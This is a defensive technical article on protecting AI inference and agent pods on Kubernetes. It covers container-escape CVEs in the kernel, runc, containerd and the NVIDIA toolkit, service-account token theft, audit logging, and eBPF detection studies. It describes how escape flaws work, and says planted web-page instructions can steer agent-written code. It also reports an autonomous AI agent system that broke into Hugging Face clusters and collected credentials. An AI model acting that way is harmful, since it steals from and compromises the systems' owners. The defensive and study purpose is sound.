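# Container escape, stolen tokens, exposed kubelets and tampered images: defending AI inference workloads on Kubernetes

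## What an inference pod can reach, and why attackers want it

Kubernetes is an open-source system that runs software in containers across a group of machines, called a cluster. A container packages a program with the libraries it needs, so it starts the same way on any machine. Companies adopted Kubernetes for web services and now also use it for AI inference, which means running a trained model to answer requests. The Cloud Native Computing Foundation, which hosts the Kubernetes project, found in its annual survey that 66% of organizations hosting generative models use Kubernetes for some or all of their inference (CNCF, 2026). In the same survey, 44% of organizations reported running no AI workloads on Kubernetes yet, so many clusters will be taking on this work for the first time.

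An attacker who gets code into one container of such a cluster holds only one program and its files. The container is valuable because from it the attacker may reach the machine beneath it, the rest of the cluster, and the cloud account billed for both. Four known classes of compromise lead there: escape from the container through a vulnerable runtime, theft of the token that identifies a pod to the cluster, abuse of the agent that manages each machine, and tampering with the images from which containers start.

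### One chat request through a cluster

Suppose a company offers a chat assistant built on an open-weight model. An engineer or a deployment pipeline first asks the cluster's API server to run the model server, the program that loads the model and answers requests. The API server is the central service through which people and programs read or change everything in the cluster. It checks who is asking and whether role-based access control (RBAC), the rules on which identity may do what, allows the request. If so, it stores a description of the pod, the smallest unit Kubernetes runs. A pod is one or more containers that share an IP address and, as Kubernetes' *Pods* explains, can share storage volumes. A scheduler then assigns the pod to a node (a physical or virtual machine in the cluster) with a free GPU.

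The kubelet, an agent on that node, then has the container runtime (software such as containerd with runc) fetch the image and create the containers. The kubelet also answers requests, normally on port 10250, which lets an administrator read a pod's logs or run a command inside it. Once the containers are running, the model server fetches the model's weights from storage, loads them into GPU memory and starts listening for requests.

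When a user's message arrives, a load balancer passes it to the node and network rules direct it to the pod, where the model server runs the model and sends back the answer. According to Kubernetes, a component called kube-proxy usually maintains these rules. The API server takes no part in this exchange, so a hostile message to the model server leaves nothing in the audit log, the API server's record of who requested what. The attacker's activity appears there only once they start sending requests to the API server.

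The pod also runs under a service account. By default, Kubernetes puts that account's token, a signed credential that proves the pod's identity, in a file inside the pod, according to Unit 42, the threat research group at Palo Alto Networks. A model server that only answers prompts usually has no reason to call the API server, but it carries the token unless someone has turned off this default. Every pod in a cluster can also talk to every other by default, and the traffic is unencrypted, according to Kubernetes' *Multi-tenancy*.

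### The shared kernel

As LearnKube's *From Linux Primitives to Kubernetes Security Contexts* points out, a container is an ordinary Linux process that runs directly on the node's kernel, though from the inside it looks like a small, separate machine. The kernel is the core of the operating system and controls memory, files and devices. All containers on a node normally share it.

Several kernel features keep the containers apart:

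- Linux namespaces limit what a process can see, giving each container its own list of processes, its own network interfaces and its own file tree. (Kubernetes also uses the word "namespace" for something unrelated, a named division of the cluster's objects.)
- Control groups, or cgroups, limit how much a process can use. The kernel slows a container that nears its CPU limit and kills one that exceeds its memory limit.
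- Capabilities limit what a process may do. Linux splits the powers of root, the administrator account, into categories, and the runtime grants a container only some of them. A further filter, seccomp, can block individual calls into the kernel.

All of this depends on the kernel enforcing its rules correctly, so a single kernel bug can undo it. In May 2026, Microsoft (2026) described such a bug, CVE-2026-31431, known as Copy Fail, which affects virtually every unpatched Linux distribution with a kernel released since 2017. A process without root or special capabilities in its container can use the flaw to become root on the node, because the containers and the host share the kernel's in-memory copies of files. Microsoft had so far seen limited exploitation, mostly testing, though the US cybersecurity agency CISA had already added the flaw to its list of known exploited vulnerabilities. Microsoft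 advised treating any remote code execution in a container as a potential compromise of the host.

Within months, *Ubuntu Container Escape Vulnerability Gets Public Exploit Before Kernel Patch Arrives* (Whittaker, 2026) reported on CVE-2026-80521, another kernel flaw that lets an unprivileged process in a container become root on the host. Kernel developers had fixed it on August 6, but Ubuntu had not yet shipped the fix in its main kernel packages when a security firm published working exploit code on September 22. Nobody had confirmed real attacks by then, but even a cluster with every available Ubuntu update installed would have been exposed.

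Root on a node gives an attacker the containers running there and the volumes mounted on it. The Kubernetes project warns that a skilled attacker could also use the permissions of the kubelet, or of other pods on the node, to reach workloads elsewhere in the cluster. Andrew Martin, who runs the security consultancy ControlPlane, said in KubeFM's *Kubernetes Security for Regulated AI Workloads* (2026) that Kubernetes namespaces do not divide up nodes, so someone who breaks out of a workload with no sensitive data reaches the kernel and from there "can probably pivot onto another node". A virtual machine offers a stronger boundary because it has its own kernel.

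### What changes when the workload is a model

A GPU needs a driver in the node's kernel and a vendor toolkit that connects the device to each container as it starts. The toolkit runs with high privilege, so a flaw in it can give an attacker access to the node, much as a flaw in the container runtime can. In *Breached in 86 seconds*, Microsoft researchers Sharma and Sedai (2026) draw on data from production clusters on Azure's Kubernetes service. They write that GPU nodes run privileged "by architectural necessity", so an attacker who compromises a container often controls the node without needing an escape technique.

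A privileged container receives all Linux capabilities and bypasses the seccomp filter and other restrictions, according to Kubernetes' *Linux kernel security constraints for Pods and containers*. The software that installs drivers needs deep access to the node, but a model server normally does not, since Kubernetes can assign it a GPU without privileged mode. A team that finds its inference pods running privileged can therefore often change that. Isolating the pods further is harder. Kubernetes recommends sandboxes, which put an extra layer between container and kernel, for workloads that need more isolation, but cautions that they may have compatibility issues with GPUs.

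A large model's weights can run to hundreds of gigabytes and take time to load, so operators tend to keep pods running and store the weights on volumes that several pods share. GPU nodes are expensive and often scarce, so operators are also tempted to fill each one with work and postpone the restarts that kernel patches require. All of these practices help an intruder, who can also steal computing time and any proprietary weights on the spot. Unit 42 lists cryptocurrency mining among the things attackers did after breaking into containers in late 2025.

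Credentials are probably the bigger attraction. A model server may need a key for the model registry or the object storage that holds its weights. If the application calls outside tools, it may hold keys for those as well. The pod can often also obtain a cloud identity from the metadata service, a local address at which cloud providers hand credentials to machines and workloads. Sharma and Sedai group what one compromised inference pod can expose into three domains:

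- service-account tokens, which work inside the cluster
- credentials for build and deployment systems, including artifact registries and model repositories
- access to the Azure account, through the identity that the pod uses for legitimate cloud calls

An attacker would normally expect to need several steps to collect all three. In the breach their article is named after, 86 seconds passed between a malicious package arriving in an inference pod and identity credentials leaving the cluster. The attacker used no catalogued vulnerability and never left the container. The request to the metadata service did not stand out, because AI pods make the same request in normal operation.

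This single timed incident shows how fast such a theft can be, but it is weaker evidence of the typical speed. Not every inference pod holds all three kinds of credential, either; one that only serves a model has little use for build credentials. Sharma and Sedai also report that 51% of the workload identities in production were completely inactive, which may be more useful to a defender. Removing an unused identity takes little effort and leaves attackers less to steal.

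### How hostile code gets into a pod

None of this is in reach until the attacker has code running in the pod. There are five main routes.

- A flaw in the serving software, or in a web application in front of it. React2Shell, a vulnerability in the React web framework that became public on December 3, 2025, let attackers run code inside application containers without logging in, and Unit 42 saw attacks on cloud services within two days. AI frameworks have had comparable flaws. Sharma and Sedai cite one in LangChain Core, a library for building applications on language models, which could turn attacker-controlled input into an object that the program trusted.
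- An unsafe model file. Some formats, notably those that use Python's pickle, can contain instructions that run when a program loads the file. Almost every production pipeline that Sharma and Sedai analysed loaded model files without scanning them.
- A malicious dataset. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes a dataset that ran code on one of the company's processing workers, which Elastic, a security software company, identifies as a production Kubernetes pod. The intruder, an autonomous AI agent system, went on to gain access to the node, collect cloud and cluster credentials and enter several internal clusters over a weekend.
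- Code that an AI agent writes and runs, whether the agent has simply made a mistake or someone has manipulated it.
- A tampered dependency, as in the 86-second breach. Inference pods often install Python packages while running, and security teams have learned to ignore the resulting alerts.

### Model servers and agent pods

Unlike the other routes, agent-written code can run without anything going wrong in the software. In an agent pod, a language model writes and executes new code all day to carry out its tasks. In a model server, the prompts change with every request, but the program and its libraries should stay the same until the next deployment, so a command shell starting in the pod is a good reason to investigate. Installing packages at startup makes a server much less predictable, which is a reason to build them into the image instead.

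Kubernetes (2026) draws much the same contrast in its introduction to Agent Sandbox, a project for running agents on clusters. It describes early generative AI requests as stateless calls that ran for perhaps 50 milliseconds, and agents as long-lived workspaces that keep their state, need a persistent identity and often run untrusted code. Google's *Unleashing autonomous AI agents* (2025), which announced the project, called letting agents run unverified code near sensitive systems and data "a fundamental security gap".

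Someone who plants instructions in a web page or document that an agent reads may be able to steer the code it writes without exploiting a software vulnerability. New processes and downloads are suspicious in a model server but routine in an agent pod, so alerts on them are of little use there. Agent Sandbox lets an idle agent shut down and later resume where it left off, so a malicious file in its workspace could still be there when it resumes. It seems safest to assume that an agent pod will at some point run hostile code, and to decide on that basis which credentials and network connections it gets. An agent pod needs a much better reason to hold any key than a model server, which can reasonably hold one to its own weights.

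### How common these attacks are

Most available attack counts come from companies that sell defences. Unit 42, one such vendor, reports from its own telemetry that Kubernetes-related threat activity, including token theft, rose 282% in a year, and that suspected theft of service-account tokens appeared in 22% of cloud environments in 2025.

The 282% matches the rise in alerts linked to token theft, from 122,465 in 2024 to 467,658 in 2025. An alert does not confirm a break-in. December 2025, the month of React2Shell, accounts for 275,210 of the 2025 alerts, and without December in either year the rise is about 70%. January 2024 was also an outlier, with almost a third of that year's alerts, and excluding both months from both years gives a rise of about 138%. The 50 customers with the most alerts produced 97.6% of the 2025 volume. Alerts did increase, but the size of the increase depends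 heavily on a few events and customers.

The 22% figure is a better guide to how widespread the problem is, because it counts environments, so one noisy customer cannot inflate it. But it covers activity that might be token theft and doesn't show how often theft succeeded. Google Cloud's *Cloud Threat Horizons Report*, from a second vendor, covers cloud intrusions in general during the second half of 2025. Of those intrusions, 83% relied on identity compromise, and attackers increasingly got in through third-party software that customers managed themselves.

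The four classes of compromise require different things of an attacker at the outset, and a single intrusion can combine several of them.

| Class of compromise | Starting position | Access gained | Section |
|---|---|---|---|
| Escape through a vulnerable runtime | Code in a container, or the ability to have the cluster start a malicious image | Root on the node, including its other containers, volumes and the kubelet's credentials | Patching and watching the container runtime and the GPU toolkit; Restricting what a pod may request and choosing a stronger boundary |
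| Theft of a service-account token | The ability to read files in a pod | Whatever RBAC allows that service account to do through the API server | Limiting and watching service-account tokens |
| Abuse of the kubelet API | A network path to the kubelet, plus weak access settings or a credential with excessive rights | Commands and data in the pods on that node | Closing the kubelet API |
| Tampered image | Control over an image, a dependency or the pipeline that builds them | Code in every pod that starts from the image, with those pods' credentials | Verifying images and dependencies |

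## Deciding what to record and what counts as unusual

Suppose an intruder in a model server reads the pod's token, uses it to fetch a cloud password stored in the cluster, and then logs in to the cloud account. The node's kernel handles the file access, the API server handles the fetch, the network carries the connections and the cloud provider handles the login. Each can record its own part if recording is on, but no single record covers the whole theft.

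| Evidence | What it records | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Audit log | Requests to the API server: who asked, for what, with what result | Activity inside containers, prompts to the model, requests sent straight to a kubelet |
| Runtime sensor (software on the node) | Processes, file access and connections inside containers | The content of encrypted requests, most GPU work |
| Network flow records | Addresses, ports, times and data volumes | The process behind a connection, and what it sent |
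| Cloud-account log | Calls to the cloud provider's services, with the identity and source address | The theft of a credential, until someone uses it |

Pods encrypt their requests to the API server, as Li, Luo and colleagues (2026) point out in *JANUS*, a study of intrusion detection on Kubernetes. A sensor therefore records a connection but not the action requested, and an attacker's request can look like a legitimate one. The audit log records the action but not the process that requested it, so an investigator has to match the log's entries to the sensor's records by time, pod address and service account. Clusters reuse pod addresses, so this works only if someone has kept a history of which pod held which address.

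### One audit record, field by field

In this made-up record, someone has stolen a model server's token and tries to run a command in another pod.

| Field | Value | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| User | Service account "model-server" in the namespace "inference" | The identity that the API server authenticated |
| Verb | create | The action requested |
| Resource | pods | The type of object, recorded with its name and namespace |
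| Subresource | exec | The function of the object: here, running a command inside the pod |
| Source address | 10.0.4.17 | Where the request came from |
| Response | 403 | The API server refused it |

Anyone who uses the token appears under the service account's name, so the user field identifies the credential but not the program using it. The source address can help distinguish the thief from the model server, but Kubernetes' *kube-apiserver Audit Configuration (v1)* explains that the field can hold several addresses and that the client can forge all but the last, which may belong to a proxy.

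Records also contain a user agent, the name a client program gives for itself. Several of Elastic's recommended rules look for unusual user agents. These rules may catch a careless intruder, but anyone can copy the name of a normal client, and Kubernetes warns that the field "must not be trusted".

Li and colleagues list both the "create" and "get" verbs for the permission to run remote commands, so a rule that matches only "create" may miss some sessions. A request to list objects does not name the ones it returns, as trackr.live's *Valid Credentials and Overbroad Grants* notes, so an alert on reads of one important secret in a namespace should also cover requests to list the secrets in that namespace.

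A model server has no reason to run commands in other pods, so the attempt should trigger an alert whether or not RBAC allows it. If RBAC had allowed it, the audit log would show the command that opened the session but nothing typed afterwards. The defender would need a runtime sensor to record the rest.

### What the four audit levels cost

Kubernetes' *Auditing* defines four levels of detail, which an administrator assigns to different requests in a policy file:

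- None records nothing. It suits frequent routine requests, such as those from kube-proxy.
- Metadata records the fields above without the content of the request or the response. That is enough to detect remote commands, reads of secrets and requests for new tokens.
- Request adds the content that the client sent. For a new pod, this shows whether someone asked for privileged mode or access to the node's files. It takes more storage, and shows the pod as requested, before the API server fills in defaults or other components change it.
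- RequestResponse adds the object that the API server returned. It takes the most space and can turn the log into a target, because a record of someone reading a secret would contain the secret. The sample policy from Kubernetes keeps secrets at Metadata for all namespaces.

An audit policy is easy to get wrong. The API server applies the first rule that matches, so a broad rule overrides a more specific one below it. A rule for pods does not cover subresources such as exec. The API server does not log requests that match no rule, and without a policy file it logs no audit events.

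Audit logs get large even at the lower audit levels. A sizing example in the Kubernetes documentation has 100 requests a second, each recorded at two stages, or 200 events a second. That is about 17 million events a day, or 17 gigabytes assuming a kilobyte per event. Recording only one stage would halve the volume. Auditing also uses memory on the API server. If the server sends events to an outside service, it drops some once its buffer fills, by default at 10,000 events. The metric apiserver_audit_error_total counts failed exports and deserves its own alert.

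### Logs that a managed service leaves off

Customers of a managed service may have to turn on control-plane logging themselves, even though the cloud provider runs the API server. Amazon EKS, the managed Kubernetes service of Amazon Web Services (AWS), offers five control-plane logs: API server, audit, authenticator, controller manager and scheduler. According to AWS's *Send control plane logs to CloudWatch Logs*, all five are off by default and the customer must enable each one. If a team hasn't done so before a break-in, it may have no record of what the intruder asked the API server to do.

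AWS charges for taking in and storing the logs. The audit log usually costs the most, according to trackr.live, which recommends measuring its volume before deciding how long to keep it. It is still worth keeping, because it is the only log that records secret reads, token requests and the creation of privileged pods. The authenticator log covers how AWS identities log in to the cluster.

AWS delivers these logs within a few minutes, on a best-effort basis. A theft as fast as the 86-second breach could be over before the first record arrives, so the audit log is more useful for catching slower attacks and for reconstructing fast ones afterward.

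To check that logging works, an engineer can use a test pod to make a harmless request that RBAC will refuse, then look for the record in the system that raises alerts. The time the record takes to appear there shows how late a real alert would be.

### How a runtime sensor works

A program must make a system call to the kernel to open a file, start another program or connect to a network. Many current sensors, including the open-source tools Falco and Tetragon, observe these calls with eBPF, a Linux feature that *FedMon* (2025) describes as a virtual machine inside the kernel. *A Study of Kernel Telemetry Options for Security-Oriented Provenance* (2026) compared several ways of capturing kernel events, and only eBPF fully met its standards for efficiency, visibility and safety.

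1. The sensor loads a small program into the kernel and attaches it to chosen points, such as the system call that starts a new process.
2. When any process on the node reaches one of those points, the small program notes which process it was, which user it ran as and which control group it belonged to. The control group identifies the container.
3. An agent outside the kernel receives the event and adds the names of the pod, its namespace and its image.
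4. The agent compares the result with its rules and raises an alert if one matches.

Ordinary containers on a node share its kernel, so one sensor can cover them all, but it misses system calls made in a pod that runs inside a virtual machine. GPU nodes are another common gap because operators often taint them to keep ordinary pods off, which can keep the sensor's pod off too. Operators can quickly check coverage by starting a shell in a test pod on each type of node and seeing whether the sensor reports it. The sensor should send its events off the node immediately, since an intruder with root can switch it off or delete what it has stored.

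### Why GPU work is hard to observe

Part of NVIDIA's GPU driver runs inside the application, according to *Revealing NVIDIA Closed-Source Driver Command Streams for CPU-GPU Runtime Behavior Insight* (Yan, Karlin and Grant, 2026). It first makes a system call to map some of the GPU's control registers into the application's memory. After that, it writes commands there without involving the kernel, so a sensor can record that a process started using the GPU but not what the process then did with it. To capture the commands, the researchers had to modify the kernel driver and pause the application each time it submitted work, which is impractical on a production server. Even a sensor that traces the driver's commands cannot observe the GPU's internal state, according to *gpu_ext* (Zheng, Yu and colleagues, 2025).

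High load is a poor clue that an intruder is mining cryptocurrency on a GPU, because a busy model server can look much the same to a sensor. *The National Research Platform* (2025) describes a shared scientific cluster whose operators first looked for miners by watching for overloaded machines, but the load was often legitimate. The operators switched to Falco, which records the commands that start each process.

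An attacker could read a model's weights from GPU memory just as quietly, but would still have to get them out of the pod. Hundreds of gigabytes going to a new destination should stand out in the flow records.

### The same shell alert in two kinds of pod

A shell alert is much less useful in agent pods than in model servers. Suppose a company runs 200 model-server pods and 200 agent pods, and its sensor raises an alert whenever a shell starts. In one month, an intruder breaks into one pod of each kind and starts five shells in each. Engineers debugging the model servers start another 15. The agents start 100 shells per pod per day, or 600,000 in 30 days.

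| Made-up example, one month | Real alerts | False alerts | Share that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shells in 200 model-server pods | 5 | 15 | 25% |
| Shells in 200 agent pods | 5 | 600,000 | 0.0008% |

Grouping alerts by pod does not help with the agents. All 200 agent pods would raise an alert and only one would be real, so choosing an alert to investigate would be no better than picking a pod at random.

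The 25% figure depends heavily on how often break-ins happen. With one break-in a year, only 5 of 185 alerts on the model servers would be real, or 2.7%. The rule would probably still be worth keeping, because that is about 15 alerts a month, few enough for someone to investigate.

Real agents can be just as noisy. King, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Effectiveness of Kernel-Level Evidence for Agent Security*, recorded 4,047 sessions of an AI agent in Docker containers, some of which included attacks. They applied the Falco default rules that suited the recordings, and every session set off at least one. The shell rule fired in 99.3% of benign sessions and 99.2% of malicious ones.

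### Alerting on outcomes

For agent pods, it makes more sense to alert on what an attack achieves than on the tools it uses. Elastic recommends this even when an approved agent is the process responsible. An intruder can more easily avoid starting a shell than avoid touching the credentials they came for, whether or not the defender uses Elastic's products.

The rules still have to be narrow. In the data from King and colleagues, Falco's rule on sensitive files fired in every session, benign or malicious, because ordinary programs read files such as the system's list of users. Three outcomes seem more useful:

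- A process reads the service-account token or a cloud credential file and is not one that normally needs it.
- A pod contacts a destination that is new for its workload. In the same study, connections to non-standard ports appeared in 13.4% of malicious sessions and 4.6% of benign ones, a modest difference but a far better one than the shell rule gave. An agent that browses the web contacts new sites all day, so its owner may need to look for large uploads instead.
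- An identity appears in a new place, such as a pod's cloud credential in use outside the cluster. The cloud-account log is the place to look.

The audit log allows similar comparisons. *Containing the Autonomous Operator* (2026), a proposed security design for agents on Kubernetes, suggests learning which requests each agent's identity normally makes and alerting on new verbs, new namespaces or unusual request rates. Intruders often ask the API server what their stolen identity may do, but so do management tools and security scanners. trackr.live advises spending a couple of weeks recording which identities ask this in each cluster, excluding the expected ones, and prioritizing cases where the same identity goes on to read secrets or create a privileged pod. Token requests need even more filtering, because kubelets make them constantly.

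Detection is useful only if someone acts on it. In the July 2026 intrusion at Hugging Face, the monitoring system linked the suspicious events but did not alert the on-call team.

### What recent studies measured

Published detection rates vary enormously, and much of the difference comes from what the researchers used as normal activity.

*Comparative Analysis of eBPF-Based Runtime Security Monitoring Tools* (Syairozi and Arizal, 2025) tested Falco, Tetragon and a third sensor, Tracee, against a container escape, a denial-of-service attack and cryptocurrency mining, running each attack 20 times. Every sensor detected every attack, on average within two seconds, with no false alarms. But the paper describes no realistic workload running alongside the attacks, so there was little to cause a false alarm. Its resource figures are more useful. Without any attack, Falco used about 43% of one processor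 core and 397 megabytes of memory, while Tetragon used less than 1% of a core and 635 megabytes.

Li and colleagues ran a harder test that mixed normal and malicious activity in the same Kubernetes workloads. They compared six detectors that flag individual processes, files and network endpoints. Their own detector had the best precision, but only 27% of the items it flagged were malicious. It found 57% of the malicious items and wrongly flagged 12% of the benign ones. About 7.5% of the test items were malicious, which is probably far more than in a normal week of production. If one item in 1,000 were malicious and the error rates stayed the same, only about 0.5% of the alerts would be real.

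King and colleagues also trained detectors on their agent sessions. They scored each detector by the chance that it ranks a random malicious session above a random benign one, where 0.5 is guessing. Falco's default rules scored 0.57. Detectors trained on system calls scored between 0.73 and 0.92 on attack types absent from their training. The best one dropped to 0.76 when the researchers hid most network addresses and temporary file names in both training and testing. The drop is consistent with the case for watching network destinations, though the detector may also have learned details specific to the laboratory.

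Another of their detectors, which also used the agent's conversation, scored only 0.66 on a different agent program. It relied on the number of temporary files, and the new program often created none. A team that changes its agent software should expect to measure normal behaviour again.

None of these three studies reports results for a GPU model server, so they don't show whether such a server is easier to monitor than an agent.

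### From alerting to blocking

An alert usually arrives after the act, but Tetragon and some other sensors can also kill a process or refuse a system call immediately. *eBPF-PATROL* (Ghimire, Bhurtel and colleagues, 2025) reports less than 2.5% overhead for its own blocking sensor, so speed may not be the main obstacle to blocking. Accuracy is a bigger one, because a false alarm takes up some attention when the sensor only alerts, but can take down a legitimate service when it blocks (youngju.dev, 2026).

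In blocking mode, Falco's default rules would have interfered with every benign session that King and colleagues recorded. Their most sensitive detector caught 98% of attacks through tampered tools, but it also wrongly flagged 2.6% of the other sessions, which it would have stopped if used for blocking.

Model servers look like better candidates, but rare legitimate events can cause trouble there too. A startup script or a health check may use a shell. If the sensor kills the health check, Kubernetes may treat the container as failed and restart it, and the server must then reload a large model. A bad rule that reaches every copy of the server at once could take the service offline.

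The safest rules to start with cover actions that should never happen. *Containing the Autonomous Operator* gives the example of a rule that kills any process that tries to open a service-account token in a sandbox that should not have one. Other rules should first run in alert-only mode through at least one deployment, model update, node restart and debugging session. If they produce no false alarms, the team can turn on blocking for one copy of the server and then extend it to the others, keeping a tested way to switch it off quickly.

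## Patching and watching the container runtime and the GPU toolkit

Privileged software on the node has to build a container before the container can isolate anything. That software processes files and settings from the image, and a bug in how it does so can let an attacker use a malicious image to gain root on the node before the image's own program has started.

### How a container starts

Wiz, a cloud security company, has described the sequence for Docker. It is much the same on a Kubernetes node with NVIDIA GPUs:

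1. The kubelet asks containerd to create the container. containerd fetches and unpacks the image, then combines the settings stored in it, such as environment variables and labels, with those in the pod's description.
2. The NVIDIA Container Toolkit, which connects containers to the GPU, adds a hook to the container's definition. A hook is a program that the runtime runs at a set point in a container's life.
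3. runc, the lower-level program that containerd calls, creates the namespaces and control groups and prepares the container's file tree.
4. The hook runs on the node as root and mounts the GPU's device files and driver libraries into the container.
5. runc applies the remaining restrictions and starts the program in the image.

During steps 3 and 4, the image's files are in place but many of the restrictions are not. runc and the hook work on those files from outside the container, with the node's privileges. If they follow a link that leads out of the container's file tree, they may read or change the node's files.

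Most of the flaws below are either race conditions, in which an attacker swaps a file after the software checks it but before the software uses it, or cases where the software accepts a setting from the image that it should have ignored.

To exploit such a flaw, an attacker must get the cluster to start an image or pod they created. Someone who has only hijacked a running model server usually can't do that unless the server's service account is allowed to create pods. But an attacker can exploit kernel flaws such as Copy Fail from inside a container that is already running.

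### A run of flaws in the GPU toolkit

| Flaw | Public since | Score out of 10 | Toolkit versions affected | Fixed in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-2024-0132 | September 2024 | 9.0 | Up to 1.16.1 | 1.17.4, after an incomplete first fix |
| CVE-2025-23359 | February 2025 | 8.3 | Up to 1.17.3 | 1.17.4 |
| CVE-2025-23266 (NVIDIAScape) | July 2025 | 9.0 | Up to 1.17.7 | 1.17.8 |
| CVE-2026-24260 | July 2026 | 8.5 | Up to 1.19.0 | 1.19.1 |

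CVE-2024-0132 was a race condition in the toolkit, which checked the paths of certain libraries in the image before mounting them. A crafted image could change where a path led between the check and the mount, causing the toolkit to mount the node's whole file system into the container. The mount was read-only, but the container could still use it to reach the runtime's control socket and have the runtime start a privileged container. Wiz found that at some cloud providers, the flaw allowed a full takeover of a Kubernetes cluster that several customers shared.

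NVIDIA's first fix left the race open in default configurations, according to Trend Micro's *Incomplete NVIDIA Patch to CVE-2024-0132 Exposes AI Infrastructure and Data*. The remaining flaw became CVE-2025-23359, which version 1.17.4 fixed by no longer mounting those libraries by default. NVIDIA also added a setting, `allow-cuda-compat-libs-from-container`, that restores the old behaviour, but it warns in the vulnerability record published by GCVE (2025) that using the setting removes the protection. A team that once turned it on to keep an old application working may still be exposed on an otherwise patched node.

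The libraries let a container built for a newer version of CUDA, NVIDIA's platform for GPU programs, run on a node with an older driver. Version 1.17.5 restored this feature through a dedicated hook called enable-cuda-compat, according to NVIDIA's *Release Notes*, but that hook contained the next container escape vulnerability.

### NVIDIAScape

Wiz reported NVIDIAScape to NVIDIA in May 2025 at Pwn2Own Berlin, a hacking contest, and NVIDIA published its security bulletin on July 15. The hook ran as root on the node but inherited its environment variables from the image. Environment variables can affect which code a program loads, so a malicious image could make the hook run the image's own code as root.

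MITRE's *CVE-2025-23266* (2025) lists the flaw as affecting versions up to 25.3.0 of the GPU Operator, which installs the toolkit and drivers across a cluster. AhnLab's *Nvidia Product Security Update Advisory* records that NVIDIA's bulletin gives 25.3.1 as the fixed version, but Wiz's *NVIDIAScape* lists 25.3.1 as affected, and GitLab's *CVE-2025-23266* (2025) lists 25.3.2 as the first fixed version. Checking the version of the toolkit itself is safer, because the operator can install a different one from its default.

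Teams that can't upgrade immediately can disable the hook with the `disable-cuda-compat-lib-hook` setting. Containers that need a newer CUDA version than the node's driver supports may then fail. The setting doesn't mitigate CVE-2025-23267, which NVIDIA fixed at the same time. Red Hat's *CVE-2025-23267* places that flaw in another hook, `update-ldcache`, where a crafted image could use a link to misdirect the toolkit.

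The Container Device Interface (CDI), a standard way of describing devices to a runtime, protects against only some toolkit vulnerabilities. Using CDI avoided CVE-2024-0132 and CVE-2025-23359, but toolkit versions before 1.17.5 were vulnerable to NVIDIAScape only in CDI mode.

The flaw from July 2026 is another race condition. Lutra Security's *CVE-2026-24260* (2026) also lists GPU Operator versions up to 26.3.1 as affected. So a node patched against NVIDIAScape in 2025 and not updated since is vulnerable again.

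### The runc flaws of November 2025

runc is the default low-level runtime for Docker, Podman and Kubernetes, according to CNCF's *runc container breakout vulnerabilities* (2025). It has had escapes before. In CVE-2024-21626, runc leaked a file descriptor, a handle to something already open on the node, and a container could use it to get out, as TuxCare's *[CLSA-2025:1763648873] runc* (2025) notes.

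The three flaws of November 2025 all concern /proc, a directory of virtual files through which programs read and change kernel settings. Some of those settings apply to the whole node, so runc normally stops containers from writing to them. *runc container breakouts via procfs writes* (Sarai, 2025) explains how each flaw let attackers get around this restriction.

| Flaw | What went wrong | What helps until the patch |
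|---|---|---|
| CVE-2025-31133 | runc covers sensitive files with a harmless one, but did not check that an attacker had not replaced the harmless file with a link | User namespaces, or running as a non-root user |
| CVE-2025-52565 | runc made the same kind of mistake when setting up the container's console | User namespaces, or running as a non-root user |
| CVE-2025-52881 | An attacker could redirect runc's own writes to a different file in /proc | Rootless containers, where runc itself has fewer privileges |

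A user namespace makes root inside the container an ordinary user on the node. AppArmor and SELinux, which restrict what individual programs may access, can each block some of the attacks, but they offer limited protection because CVE-2025-52881 lets an attacker prevent runc from applying their rules to the container.

Sarai scored all three flaws 7.3 for runc itself, but expected a much higher severity for systems such as Kubernetes. Attackers can exploit them only when someone starts a container with a custom mount configuration. A Dockerfile, the recipe for building an image, can contain such a configuration, so the machines that build images need the patch as well as the GPU nodes.

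In May 2026 containerd fixed CVE-2026-46680, which let a crafted image run as root in a pod that forbade it. containerd's *GHSA-fqw6-gf59-qr4w* (2026) recommends setting a numeric user ID in the pod spec, which overrides the user set in the image. Kubernetes 1.34 and later also appear to enforce the ban on root properly.

The patched versions were 1.2.8, 1.3.3 and 1.4.0-rc.3, but 1.2.8 is no longer a good choice because support for the 1.2 branch was due to end in April 2026, according to the release notes for *runc v1.4.0*. A minor flaw followed in June 2026, with fixes in 1.3.6 and 1.4.3. It lets a malicious image delete or create a few specific files on the node, and Sarai (2026), in *CVE-2026-41579*, rates it 3.3. It affects containerd users but not Docker users.

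### containerd's turn in June 2026

containerd sits above runc and has its own dealings with untrusted images. Karp (2026), in a notice of new patch releases for the containerd project, announced fixes for five flaws, three of them critical:

- CVE-2026-53488. containerd copied labels from the image to the container without checking them. If a plugin on the node acts on those labels, a malicious image may be able to run commands on the node. The only workaround is to use trusted images, according to Docker's *CVE-2026-53488*.
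- CVE-2026-53492. containerd can restore a container from a checkpoint, a saved copy of its state. It trusted device requests stored in the checkpoint, so a user with permission to create pods could obtain extra devices or parts of the node's file system. This works only where CDI is on and defines a suitable device, which makes GPU nodes more likely targets than most.
- CVE-2026-50195. A crafted checkpoint could plant a malicious image in the node's cache under the name of a legitimate one. Another pod that reuses the cached copy would then run the attacker's code under its own identity, without the attacker ever needing root on the node.

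Versions 2.1.9, 2.2.5 and 2.3.2 fix all of these. The label flaw also affected older branches and has fixes in 1.7.33 and 2.0.10.

Several teams found the label and cache flaws independently, including Anthropic researchers working with Claude and a Google team using Gemini. Attackers can also use AI models to search the same open-source code, which is a reason to patch quickly even when nobody has reported an attack.

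### How serious is an escape?

Wiz called NVIDIAScape a systemic risk to AI services. It was most concerned about cloud services where customers run their own containers on shared GPU machines. One malicious customer could take over such a machine and steal or alter the data and models of everyone else on it.

Ashur and Hassan's (2025) *Understanding the NVIDIAScape (CVE‑2025‑23266) Container Toolkit Vulnerability*, written for Upwind, another security company, is calmer. It notes that an attacker must first get a container running on a GPU node that uses the toolkit. In many managed Kubernetes services that node is a virtual machine, so an attacker who escaped the container would still be inside the virtual machine. Red Hat's *CVE-2025-23266* likewise rates the flaw Important rather than Critical, because an attacker can't exploit it remotely. CISA had recorded no exploitation when the flaw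 became public.

Wiz is right about any node that runs containers for people who don't trust each other, whether it belongs to a GPU cloud provider, a university cluster, or a company platform where many teams can start their own images. The same is true of physical GPU servers without virtual machines.

Upwind is mostly right about a company that runs only its own images on virtual machines in a public cloud. The virtual machine should keep the attacker away from other customers, but it does not protect the company's own pods on that node, whose weights and tokens the attacker can now read. Stolen credentials also work outside the virtual machine. If one gives access to the company's model storage, the damage could be severe even though the attacker never escaped the virtual machine.

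Getting a malicious container running is easier than Red Hat's rating implies, because an engineer trying out a public image may run it for the attacker. Wiz advises defenders to first patch the nodes likely to run public or untrusted images, whether or not those nodes are exposed to the internet.

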